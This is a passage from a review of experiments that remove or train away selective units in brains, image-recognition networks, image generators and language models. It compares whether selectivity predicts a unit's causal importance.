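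Researchers can also choose neurons for such a test by measures other than tuning. In *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions* (2025), researchers trained a decoder to tell whether a mouse was pushing or pulling from neural activity in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. They chose the neurons with the largest weights for each action, then activated either group while the mouse pushed or pulled. This method takes account of how useful the neurons' signals are in combination, but the brain may weight them differently from the decoder.

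None of these behavioural experiments tested whether the chosen neurons are necessary for the behaviour. The technique in *Two-Photon Bidirectional Control and Imaging of Neuronal Excitability with High Spatial Resolution* (2018) can also silence chosen neurons. But silencing 14 reward-zone cells might have little effect, because Robinson and colleagues found an average of 49 such cells in the microscope's field of view alone, and the remaining cells could compensate.

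The numbers may not apply to primates, whose later visual stages may depend more on whole columns of similarly tuned neurons than on a few scattered cells. Fetsch and colleagues silenced clusters in monkey MT that probably each contained far more than 14 cells, yet the effect on choices was small.

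## Removing selective units from image-recognition networks

In an image-recognition network, unlike in a brain, researchers can ablate every unit in turn and compare the damage with the unit's selectivity. Morcos and colleagues did this in 2018 and concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance. Later that year, Zhou and colleagues replied that selective units do matter, but each for only a few classes. Later experiments have shown that their importance also depends on which layer they are in and how many the experimenter removes.

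### Selectivity and damage to all classes together

Morcos and colleagues tested three networks. The simplest had two hidden layers and learned to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The second was an 11-layer convolutional network that sorted the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The third was a 50-layer residual network, a convolutional design in which some connections skip layers, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The researchers set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the loss on test images rose.

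They compared each unit's selectivity with the damage caused by removing it, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two measures put the units in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.095 in the digit network, where removing many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. It was −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, so the more selective feature maps tended to matter less. Selective feature maps were no more important than others in the ImageNet network either.

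The negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network came mostly from the early layers. In later layers, selectivity and damage were unrelated.

Morcos and colleagues repeated the experiments with mutual information in place of the selectivity index. Mutual information was also generally a poor predictor of a unit's importance, although the two seemed somewhat related in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, identify highly selective units as the most important. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, point out that removing those units can test whether the network relies on them.

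Morcos and colleagues chose to clamp units to zero rather than to their mean activation after finding that clamping to the mean did more damage as they removed larger and larger sets of feature maps from CIFAR-10 networks. That comparison doesn't show whether choosing zero or the mean would have changed the ranking of single units, as it did in the toy face detector.

They also suggested that highly selective units might harm a network. Their evidence was indirect. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same design, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation, which makes units less selective, also made networks more robust to ablation. But batch normalisation changes much else about training, so these results don't show that selectivity itself does harm. A direct test would require training networks to be more or less selective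 and comparing their accuracy.

### What an average over 365 classes hides

Zhou and colleagues accepted the finding about overall performance but also measured the damage to each class. When they removed the bed unit from AlexNet, overall accuracy on the 365 kinds of place fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

Because overall accuracy is the average of the 365 class accuracies, youth hostels and bedrooms contribute only (23 + 15) / 365, or 0.10 points, to the overall drop of 0.2. The other 363 classes lose only about 0.1 points each on average, and a few of them improve slightly. If removing a different unit lowered accuracy by half a point in every class, overall accuracy would fall by 0.5 points, more than twice as much as for the bed unit, although no single class would change noticeably. Ranking units by the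 overall drop in accuracy therefore favours those that help a little with every class.

For each unit, Zhou and colleagues reported the largest drop in accuracy that its removal caused in any one class, which they called the max class accuracy drop. It was 23 points for the bed unit and 50 points, in the waterfall class, for a unit that responded to waterfalls. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, more than half the units had a max class accuracy drop of over 10 points. Removing a single unit from any of the three layers they plotted never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

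The largest accuracy drop across 365 classes will look impressive even if the changes are due to chance. Each class had 200 test images. If removing a unit changed ten answers in every class, each equally likely to change for better or worse, the largest drop would usually be four or five percentage points. Drops of more than 10 points are hard to explain this way.

As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of units from a layer instead of single units. They rotated the layer's activity at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated it back. Removing a real unit generally caused a larger maximum drop in class accuracy than removing a random mixture, so losing an arbitrary part of the layer's activity doesn't fully explain the damage to particular classes.

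The more selective a unit was, the less its removal tended to reduce overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but the more it tended to reduce accuracy on the worst-affected class. Zhou and colleagues describe the second correlation as particularly strong. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the Morcos study, put it at about 0.22 and call it relatively weak. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant for every class.

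Selectivity is much better at predicting which class a unit's removal will harm most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each unit's selectivity for every class, using units from three copies of AlexNet. The classifier then predicted which class would lose the most accuracy when a unit was removed from either of two other copies. It was right 38% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. Similarly, in area MT, a site's preferred direction predicted which way current would push the monkey's choices but was a poor predictor of how far.

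The summed absolute value of a unit's weights, already known as a good guide for pruning, predicted both kinds of damage.

### Comparing units within one layer

Differences between layers can also distort the comparison. In all three of the networks that Morcos and colleagues tested, removing units from early layers did more damage than removing them from later ones. In the two convolutional networks, selectivity also increased with depth. Suppose a network has two layers of three units each:

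| Layer | Selectivity of the three units | Damage from removing each |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Second | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 1, 2, 3 |

Within each layer, the more selective units are always more important. But the rank correlation across all six units is −0.54, because the second layer is more selective and less important as a whole. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

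Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found this reversal in fully connected networks, where each unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. They trained dozens of networks on each of three image collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures called FashionMNIST. They scored units by mutual information and by a second measure,

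KL selectivity = max over classes y of D(P(activity | y) ‖ P(activity)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The score is high if the unit behaves very differently for at least one class. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is active for one class and silent for the rest has a KL selectivity of 3.32 bits, though its mutual information is only 0.47.

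Amjad and colleagues then removed units cumulatively, starting with either the lowest or the highest scores, and compared the damage with that from removing units in random order. If a score identifies important units, removing the lowest-scoring units first should do less damage than removing units in random order.

When they ranked all the units of an MNIST network together by mutual information, removing the lowest-ranked units first did more damage than removing units at random. The effect was severe in networks trained with dropout, which silences random units during training. Nearly all the units they removed first were in the first layer, and the second layer needed them to build its class-specific signals.

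When they ranked the units in each layer separately, the relationship reversed. Units with high mutual information or high KL selectivity were generally more important than others in the same layer, at least in networks with rectified units, whose activity cannot fall below zero. In the second layer of the FashionMNIST networks, however, removing the units with the lowest KL selectivity did more damage than removing units at random. The relationship was weak in networks with batch normalisation.

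Simpson's paradox can't fully explain the original result for CIFAR-10, because Morcos and colleagues found the negative correlation within individual early layers. Their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, which may partly explain that correlation.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, also found that class-selective units mattered less than others in early layers. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on ImageNet and divided it into four modules of successive layers. Within each module, they removed feature maps either in order of selectivity or at random. Removing the most selective feature maps first did less damage than random removal in the first three modules but more in the last, as one would expect close to the network's classification output.

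Ranadive and colleagues repeated the test at different stages of training. In two of the first three modules, selective feature maps were clearly more important during the first few epochs (passes through the training images) than later. Even then, removing random maps did more damage than removing selective ones. They think the selective units in the early layers of a finished network are left over from a crude strategy the network used at the start of training.

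Class selectivity may be the wrong kind of selectivity to measure in early layers. A unit that detects vertical edges is useful for recognising doors, trees and bottles, so it scores low on class selectivity. Ukita measured selectivity for orientation instead. According to Amjad and colleagues, he found that removing orientation-selective filters from shallow layers did more damage than removing unselective ones, while removing filters from deeper layers had little overall effect. Morcos and colleagues had warned that their conclusion might not extend to selectivity for features, and it apparently doesn't in early layers.

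### Removing groups of units

Removing units one at a time can miss redundancy, as with the two interchangeable units in the toy face detector. According to Amjad and colleagues, Meyes and colleagues found that removing two units together from a digit-recognition network often did more damage than the two separate removals combined. Amjad and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 network lost the ability to classify images only after they had removed about 250 of the 500 units in its fourth hidden layer, starting with the highest-scoring, even though 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy.

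Training affects how redundant a network's units are. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the maximum class drop became much smaller for every unit in that layer. The network had spread its information about each class over many units, so no class depended heavily on any one of them.

Scores for single units can also miss units that are useful only in combination. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two units, each either on or off, and two classes. An image belongs to the first class if exactly one unit is on, and to the second otherwise. Each unit is on for half the images in each class, so its selectivity and its mutual information with the class are both zero. Yet the two units together identify the class perfectly, and removing either one reduces the network's accuracy to chance.

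Zhou and colleagues used greedy ablation to find the groups of units that a class depends on. They removed the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on the class, then the unit whose loss most reduced the remaining accuracy, and so on. On average, removing five units from AlexNet's last convolutional layer lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made a negligible difference.

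*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* reports a similar experiment on VGG-16, a larger network trained on the same 365 kinds of place. Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced the network's ability to tell ski resorts from all other places. The four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four lowered accuracy on this two-way test from 81.4% to 64.0%.

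| Units removed | Ski resort against all other places | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy from guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

Without the 20 units, the network could barely recognise ski resorts, but its overall accuracy hardly changed. With only those 20 left in the layer, it could still recognise ski resorts and little else. The same was true of the other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by 3.6 percentage points. The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured the effect of removing them on different images, so they had not just picked units that looked important by chance.

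Both experiments chose units by their effect, so the large effects of the chosen units are not by themselves evidence about selectivity. However, important units tended to be more active for the classes whose recognition depended on them, and units important to many classes matched visual concepts such as snow or trees more closely than units important to one class or none. A unit that detects snow can help the network recognize ski resorts, glaciers and ice rinks, so it may be only modestly selective for any one of these classes even though it is highly selective for snow.

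Nobody retrained these networks after removing the units. Research on compressing networks has shown that retraining can often restore overall accuracy after many units are removed, much as monkeys recovered with practice after lesions in MT. The figures therefore measure how much the networks rely on these units once training is finished, and further training might restore the lost accuracy without them.

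### Switching units off and on in image generators

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) produce images instead of classifying them. They learn to turn a list of random numbers into a realistic picture, such as a church with trees around it. A "tree unit" in a GAN is active at places where the finished picture will contain trees, rather than in response to trees in an input image. It may help to produce those trees, or it may just happen to be active when other units produce them.

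Bau and colleagues removed units from a GAN that generated pictures of churches. They picked the 20 units in one layer whose activity best matched the position of trees. Removing them reduced the area of trees by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. Buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Because the researchers chose the units only by their match with trees, not by their effect on the pictures, this is better evidence than greedy ablation that selectivity predicts causal importance, at least for a group of units.

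Nearly half of the tree area remained, however, so the group was not the only source of trees. Redundancy seems to be common in these generators. *GAN Dissection* (2018) reports a living-room generator in which 65 of the 512 units in one layer matched sofas. Bau and colleagues also examined a kitchen generator in which one unit's activity could identify pictures with a large window 78.2% of the time, but the generator often drew large windows while this unit was inactive. So the unit indicates windows reasonably well but isn't necessary for generating them.

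Bau and colleagues also forced units on, setting the 20 units that best matched doors to a high level of activity at one place in the picture. When that place was on a building, a door usually appeared, in a size and style that suited it. Doors appeared most easily where there had been a window. In the sky or on a tree, the same activity almost never produced a door.

Activating the door units is therefore enough to produce a door only where the rest of the network allows one. An experimenter who activated them only in the sky of an image would wrongly conclude that they had nothing to do with doors. Similarly, when Shahbazi and colleagues stimulated central IT cortex in monkeys, what the animals seemed to see depended on the picture in front of them.

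### Lesions of face, body, scene and word units

Researchers have also removed units that prefer a broad category, such as faces, to imitate lesions of the brain's category-selective areas. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues found in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* that networks trained to recognise both faces and objects developed a separate system for each. Training the networks on face recognition as its own task might have encouraged this separation.

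Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, used a version of AlexNet trained without labels. The training only required it to represent each ImageNet photograph differently from the others and to represent altered versions of the same photograph similarly. They ran a localizer on every layer to find selective units, using the same pictures that researchers had used to find category-selective areas in people. They found separate groups of units that preferred faces, bodies, scenes or written words. In one late layer, the four groups together made up 35.7% of the units.

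To measure recognition, Prince and colleagues trained a readout that used the network's final activity to sort images into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the top five predictions, and the intact network's accuracy averaged 61.5%. They then set all the units in one group to zero, in every layer at once.

Removing the face units lowered accuracy by an average of 53.2 points on the ten categories it harmed most. Removing the scene units raised accuracy on the same ten by 2.4 points. Across all 1,000 categories, the patterns of damage from removing different groups of units were almost unrelated (an average correlation of 0.02). The researchers used separate images to choose the ten worst-affected categories and to measure the damage, so chance can't explain such a large drop. But the drop for a typical category may be far smaller,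 since these ten are the extreme cases.

ImageNet has no category called "face". The categories most impaired by removing the face units included several breeds of dog, along with seat belts and cradles, which often appear in photographs with people. Removing the word units impaired recognition of insects, padlocks and dust jackets. A localizer that compares faces with a few other kinds of picture can't show that the same units also help the network recognize dogs.

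The strength of the units' ordinary responses better predicted which categories would suffer. The more strongly a category activated a group of units in the intact network, the more the network's accuracy on that category fell when the group was removed. The correlation between activity and damage averaged 0.57 in size, so activity accounted for about a third of the variation in damage between categories. When Prince and colleagues instead removed random groups with the same number of units in each layer, this relationship almost disappeared, and no particular categories were especially badly affected.

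The comparison with random groups shows that the damage is specific to certain categories because the removed units share a preference, not because of how many were removed. It doesn't show that selective units matter more overall, since removing a random group could reduce average accuracy just as much by damaging every category a little.

By contrast, when Rajalingham and DiCarlo silenced parts of IT cortex in monkeys, how strongly the silenced neurons responded to objects did not predict which pairs of objects would become harder to tell apart. The difference in tasks probably explains this. The monkeys chose between two objects, which might excite the silenced neurons equally. When a network has 1,000 possible answers, most of the alternatives to a dog are things like teapots and bridges, and a unit's strong response to dogs helps rule these out.

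Removing face units from one layer also weakens face signals in later layers. When Prince and colleagues silenced only the face units in the first five layers, the next layer responded much less to faces, while its responses to other categories fell less.

### Which results agree

The table sorts the main comparisons by where the units were, how many the researchers removed and how they measured the damage. It leaves out experiments that chose units by the effect of removing them.

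| Layers | Units removed | Measure of damage | Did selective units matter more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, convolutional | One at a time | Loss over all classes | No, they mattered less in the CIFAR-10 network (Morcos and colleagues) |
| Early and middle, convolutional | Growing groups | Overall accuracy | No, they mattered less than random units (Ranadive and colleagues) |
| Each layer separately, fully connected | Growing groups | Overall accuracy | Generally yes, with rectified units (Amjad and colleagues) |
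| Late, convolutional | One at a time | Loss over all classes | No relationship (Morcos and colleagues) |
| Last module, convolutional | Growing groups | Overall accuracy | Yes (Ranadive and colleagues) |
| AlexNet's units together | One at a time | Accuracy on the worst-affected class | Yes, but weakly (Zhou and colleagues) |
| All layers at once | A whole category-selective group | Accuracy on each category | Yes, for categories that activate the group (Prince and colleagues) |

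The original dispute largely disappears when the results are compared on the same measure. Morcos and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues agree that removing a single selective unit harms overall performance no more than removing an unselective one. Only Zhou and colleagues measured the harm to individual classes. The correlation they found may need correcting, because it covers all of AlexNet's units together, and differences between layers could have made it stronger or weaker than it would be within one layer.

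The two results for late layers probably differ because of the number of units removed at once. Both come from 50-layer residual networks trained on ImageNet, and both studies set units to zero and used essentially the same selectivity index. Selective units in late layers may be redundant, so that removing one hardly matters but removing many does.

Results for the early layers still conflict. Class-selective units were less important than others in convolutional networks but more important in fully connected ones, even when researchers compared units within the same layer or module. Batch normalisation or the kind of feature that early convolutional layers detect may explain the difference, and an experiment that changed only one of these at a time could decide between them. All of the networks in the table are convolutional or fully connected, so it would also be worth repeating the comparisons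 in vision transformers, which use attention to combine information from distant parts of an image.

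## Training image networks to have more or less selectivity

Ablation shows how much a finished network relies on a unit, but not whether the network needed to learn it. AlexNet learned its other weights alongside the bed unit, and a copy that never developed such a unit might have learned to recognise youth hostels equally well. Conversely, a unit that the finished network can easily do without may have been important earlier in training.

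Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, trained networks to have more or less selectivity than usual and compared how well the networks classified new images.

### A penalty or a reward for selectivity

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss. Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the usual loss, called cross-entropy:

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean selectivity.

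Mean selectivity is the class selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues, averaged over the feature maps in each layer and then over the layers, so that layers with many feature maps don't dominate. Training reduces selectivity when α is negative, because selectivity then adds to the loss, and increases selectivity when α is positive. With α at −1, for example, lowering mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the loss by 0.13, as much as raising the probability of the right class from 0.44 to 0.50.

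They left out the output layer because its units stand for the classes and so have to be selective. For each value of α, they trained 20 copies of each network from different random starting weights.

The main network was ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. With ordinary training its mean selectivity was 0.35, which means a unit with that index responds about twice as strongly to its preferred class as to the others. The network did best at a mean selectivity of 0.22, where the ratio is about 1.6. The other two networks were trained on CIFAR-10.

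| Network | Mean selectivity, ordinary training | Mean selectivity with the penalty | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 (51.6% to 53.6%) |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | None detected |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None detected |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About −2 |
| VGG16-like | 0.35 | About 0.07 | −0.5 |
| VGG16-like | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 |

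All three networks could lose most of their class selectivity with little or no loss of accuracy. Only ResNet18 became more accurate, and its accuracy fell by increasing amounts once mean selectivity dropped below about 0.10. The improvement doesn't prove that selectivity was harmful, because an extra penalty during training can help a network generalise for other reasons.

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network, even at the weakest setting. ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25% at the strong setting of α = 5. In ResNet20 the reward also left some units permanently inactive. Accuracy remained poor when Leavitt and Morcos switched to a type of unit that cannot become permanently inactive, which suggests that inactive units alone did not cause the drop.

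They also applied the penalty to only a few layers at a time. Applying it to the first three layers improved ResNet18 and hardly affected ResNet20. Applying it to the last three improved ResNet18 by less than half a point at best and made ResNet20 worse. In the ablation experiments, class-selective units had likewise been least useful in the early layers of convolutional networks.

### Did the selectivity move to combinations of units?

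A network could satisfy the penalty without losing any selectivity by spreading it over several units. Suppose unit P has activity 6 for cats and 4 for dogs, and unit Q has 4 for cats and 6 for dogs. Each has an index of only 0.2. But three times P minus twice Q is 10 for cats and 0 for dogs, which gives an index of 1. The next layer can easily compute that combination, so the network would still have a cat detector, spread across the two units.

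Leavitt and Morcos checked in two ways whether the penalty had only remixed the units. The first was canonical correlation analysis, which compares two networks' activity while ignoring differences that a simple remixing of units could produce. If the penalty had only remixed the units, a penalised network should resemble an ordinary one as closely as two penalised networks resemble each other. It resembled the ordinary one less at every penalty strength except the weakest in ResNet18, and the difference grew with the penalty. So the penalty did more than remix the units, although this comparison alone can't show that selectivity is what the networks lost.

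For a second, direct check of selectivity, Leavitt and Morcos used an optimisation program to search each layer for the most selective set of weighted combinations of units, then measured how selective those combinations were on separate images. The program recovered less selectivity as the penalty used in training increased, which is good evidence that the penalty reduced selectivity in combinations as well as in single units.

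The penalty didn't eliminate the selectivity that could be recovered from combinations of units, though. The combinations were always more selective than the units themselves, and in the last two convolutional layers the recoverable selectivity was almost the same whatever the penalty. This is unsurprising because the output layer is a set of weighted combinations that must tell the classes apart. The search covered only weighted sums and could have missed the best ones. Leavitt and Morcos also had to shift each combination's activity so that its lowest value was zero before calculating the selectivity index. The index is sensitive to such shifts, so the scores for combinations and single units are not strictly comparable.

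The experiments show that these networks can work well when class information is spread thinly over many units, but not that they can work without any class-selective signals.

### Blurred images and adversarial images

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, tested similar networks on altered images and found that the best level of selectivity depended on the kind of alteration.

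Ordinary corruptions, such as blur or noise, did less harm to networks with low selectivity. With a fairly strong penalty (α = −2), ResNet18's average accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet photographs rose from 13.5% to 17%. It improved on all 15 kinds of corruption, and ResNet50 improved on 14. The results were similar after the researchers corrected for the networks' better accuracy on clean images.

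Adversarial images gave the opposite result. An attacker with access to a network's weights can calculate tiny pixel changes that are especially likely to cause a mistake. Networks with low selectivity were more vulnerable to these attacks, and networks with high selectivity were less vulnerable. Conversely, training networks to resist such attacks made their units more selective, while a training method that improves resistance to image corruption made them less selective.

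Leavitt and Morcos think low-selectivity networks are easier to attack because more of their units react to any given change in the image. In support, they found that small changes to the pixels had a larger effect on the output of these networks, and that the resulting changes in activity varied along more independent dimensions. They did not manipulate the number of dimensions separately, so it may accompany the vulnerability without causing it. Selectivity made no difference on a third test, a collection of unaltered photographs that other networks tend to misclassify.

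### Selectivity over the course of training

If networks can do without so much class selectivity, why do they learn it? Ranadive and colleagues tracked ResNet-50 through 90 epochs of training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. In the first three modules, it fell over the next few epochs and then levelled off, while in the last it stayed high, at about 0.7. In their ablations, the last module was also the only one where selective feature maps mattered more than random ones.

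To test whether the early surge was useful, they applied a very strong penalty (α = −20) to the first three modules, starting at different times.

| When the penalty applied | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start, and kept on | Much worse, with no recovery by epoch 60 |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onward | Close to ordinary training |
| For the first four epochs only | Worse at first, recovered by epoch 20 |

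Only networks that had the penalty during the first epoch performed worse. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that class-selective units are essential at that stage. That seems too strong, because the bottom row of the table shows that a network that missed the surge could still catch up once the penalty was removed. The surge may therefore speed up learning without being necessary for it.

The penalty could also have disrupted training for reasons largely unrelated to selectivity. A network that assigns equal probability to 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of 6.9. At α = −20, a mean selectivity of 0.3 adds another 6 to the loss, so at the start of training the penalty is nearly as large as the classification loss. Weaker penalties did less harm, and training with α = −1 hardly differed from ordinary training. Rewarding selectivity during the first four epochs, or only the first, was also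 harmful. Ranadive and colleagues take this to mean that networks naturally learn about the right amount of selectivity, but the result would also fit the idea that any strong interference at the start is damaging. Testing an equally strong penalty on an unrelated property of the units would help to separate the two explanations.

The penalty's strength also explains why these results don't contradict the earlier ones. Leavitt and Morcos also applied their penalty from the start of training, but ResNet18 did best at α = −1.

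Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the early selective units provide a shortcut. Under this hypothesis, the network at first behaves almost like a single linear layer. Units in the early modules detect crude signals of each class, and the skip connections carry these signals to the later modules, which use them almost unchanged. As training continues, the later modules learn to combine more general features, and the crude signals become less useful.

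The evidence for this is that activity in the early and late modules was very similar during the first few epochs and then diverged. The shortcut would produce similar activity, but the similarity doesn't show that the later modules were using the early class signals. A more direct test would be to block those signals during the first epoch while leaving the early units selective. Ranadive and colleagues say that the mechanism remains unknown.

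*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) found a similar rise and fall with a different measure. It scored each unit by how easily a program could predict which of two images would activate the unit more, after comparing them with images that activated it strongly or weakly. These scores correlated closely with people's performance on the same task (0.80 across units). In a ResNet-50, the average score jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch and then declined for the rest of training, even as accuracy improved.

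They suspect that the network first learns simple detectors, for colours or basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. That would fit the shortcut hypothesis, since a patch of blue is a crude but quick clue that a photograph shows a fish. But this explanation is also untested. The jump in interpretability came mainly from the later layers, and early layers didn't improve at first, whereas class selectivity surged in every module.

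### Which kinds of selectivity are unnecessary?

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in individual units is neither necessary nor sufficient for these networks to classify images. "Necessary" here means that a network has to learn selective units to perform well, not that a trained network relies on the ones it has.

The evidence is strong that networks don't need high average selectivity, but weaker that they don't need any selectivity at all, because the most extreme reductions did lower accuracy by a point or two. A network with almost no selectivity on average could also still contain a few selective units that matter. In a layer of 64 units, for example, one unit with an index of 0.7 and 63 with an index of 0 have a mean of about 0.01.

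Selectivity can even rise in some units of a network and fall in others. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) compares image models of different sizes, using another AI model to judge whether each neuron responds to a single concept. In larger models, a greater share of the neurons with close counterparts in other models responded to a single concept, but a smaller share of the remaining neurons did.

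Increasing selectivity made the networks perform worse, which shows that selectivity alone doesn't guarantee good performance. But mean selectivity doesn't depend on which classes the units prefer. If every unit in a layer responded only to cats, mean selectivity would be 1, the maximum, and the layer would be useless for telling dogs from horses. The experiments therefore leave open whether a well-chosen set of selective units would guarantee good performance.

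The penalty also applied only to selectivity for classes, so it could leave units that detect features such as edges untouched.

In their paper on falsifiable research, Leavitt and Morcos describe a test that would cover selectivity for features such as curves. If a network relies on single curve-detecting units, removing one should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to the unit's selectivity. If the network relies more on combinations of units, removing the combination that best represents curves should lower accuracy more than removing any single unit.

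The training experiments above all used convolutional networks. Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, instead fine-tuned three sizes of Swin-Transformer, a vision transformer, on ImageNet while discouraging neurons that seemed to respond to a single feature. They replaced such a neuron's activity with its mean. Because training may then push the underlying activity even higher, they also reversed the direction of the training signal that reached the neuron.

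Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, for example from 83.2% to 83.5% in the middle-sized network. The direction agrees with the ResNet18 result, but most of the learning happened before the intervention began, and each update reduced the targeted property by only about 0.01%. Wang and colleagues also identified the neurons by how far their activity on an image differed from its usual level, without checking what the image showed. A neuron that responds strongly to several unrelated but rare things would score as high as one that responds to a single class.

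## Removing selective neurons from language models

Researchers choose which units to remove from a language model in two main ways. A localizer finds the units whose responses differ most between two kinds of text. Attribution finds the units whose activity seems to affect the output most. Only the experiments with localizers test whether selectivity predicts causal importance, and their results are mixed.

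### Choosing units by their responses

A language model passes a list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds its results to those numbers. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In the localizer experiments, a unit is one number in the list at the output of one layer. A Llama model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer therefore has 131,072 units.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a localizer that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of the human brain. It has four steps:

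1. Give the model 240 sentences of 12 words each and 240 strings of 12 made-up words, such as "LUT REE UMLY LOND".
2. Record the size of every unit's activity at the end of each text.
3. For each unit, calculate t = (mean for sentences − mean for non-words) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂), where v₁ and v₂ are the variances for the two kinds of text and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of texts.
4. Select the units with the highest t across the whole model, for example the top 1%.

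When both sets contain n texts, t equals d′ × √(n/2), where d′ is the measure that Afraz and colleagues used for face-selective sites in monkeys. Ranking units by t therefore gives the same order as ranking them by d′.

AlKhamissi and colleagues found language-selective units in 18 models and set them to zero in ten of those models. They scored the models on three collections of language tests, which included choosing between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Removing 0.125% of the units, or about 164 in the Llama model, lowered scores by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. With 1% of the units removed, one model continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool", but it completed the sentence correctly after losing a random 1%.

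Language-selective units matter more than the average unit, but the experiment doesn't show that they matter only for language. People with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people. A language model, however, receives every task as text, and AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't do any task without its language units.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used narrower contrasts covering 67 points of English grammar. Each point had 1,000 pairs of sentences, with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence per pair. In each of seven models, they used half the pairs to localize units and the other half to test whether the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability after units were zeroed. Zeroing the top 1% of units lowered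 accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for a random 1%. Two models, which lost 20.9 and 12.7 points, account for nearly two-thirds of the total drop. The other five lost 3.9 points on average, and one of them lost only 0.8.

For some points of grammar, the units selected from two halves of the data overlapped by 95%, while for others the overlap was only 63%. How consistently the units responded did not predict how much accuracy fell when they were removed.

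### Localizers for social and mathematical reasoning

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried two other localizers from neuroscience. One compares hard with easy arithmetic. The other compares ten stories about a person's false belief to ten about an outdated photograph or map, so that only the first set requires reasoning about someone's mind. Removing the top 1% of units had the expected effect in only three of ten models for mathematics and four of ten for social reasoning.

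Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, using 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also accept images. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters. The researchers zeroed the top 1% of localized units, a random 1%, or the 1% that were least active during the localizer task. They then tested each model on three sets of questions about people's beliefs or three sets of mathematical questions.

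Removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than removing the controls on any of the six tests. On MATH, a collection of competition-style problems, removing the least active units did significantly more damage than removing either the top units or random ones. Zeroing a unit changes nothing if the unit is already at zero, so at least some of the least active units must have been active on these problems. The localizer used only addition and subtraction, which may not activate the units needed for geometry or algebra.

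The localized units weren't specific to their tasks either. On all three tests of social reasoning, removing the units localized with arithmetic lowered performance more than removing those localized with stories about beliefs.

The small number of stories may be part of the problem. With ten stories of each kind, chance alone would give 1% of units a d′ above about 1.1, compared with about 0.2 for 240 texts of each kind. A d′ of 1.1 would be enough for a unit to count as face-selective in Afraz and colleagues' experiment. A top 1% chosen using only ten stories of each kind could therefore include many units with no real preference.

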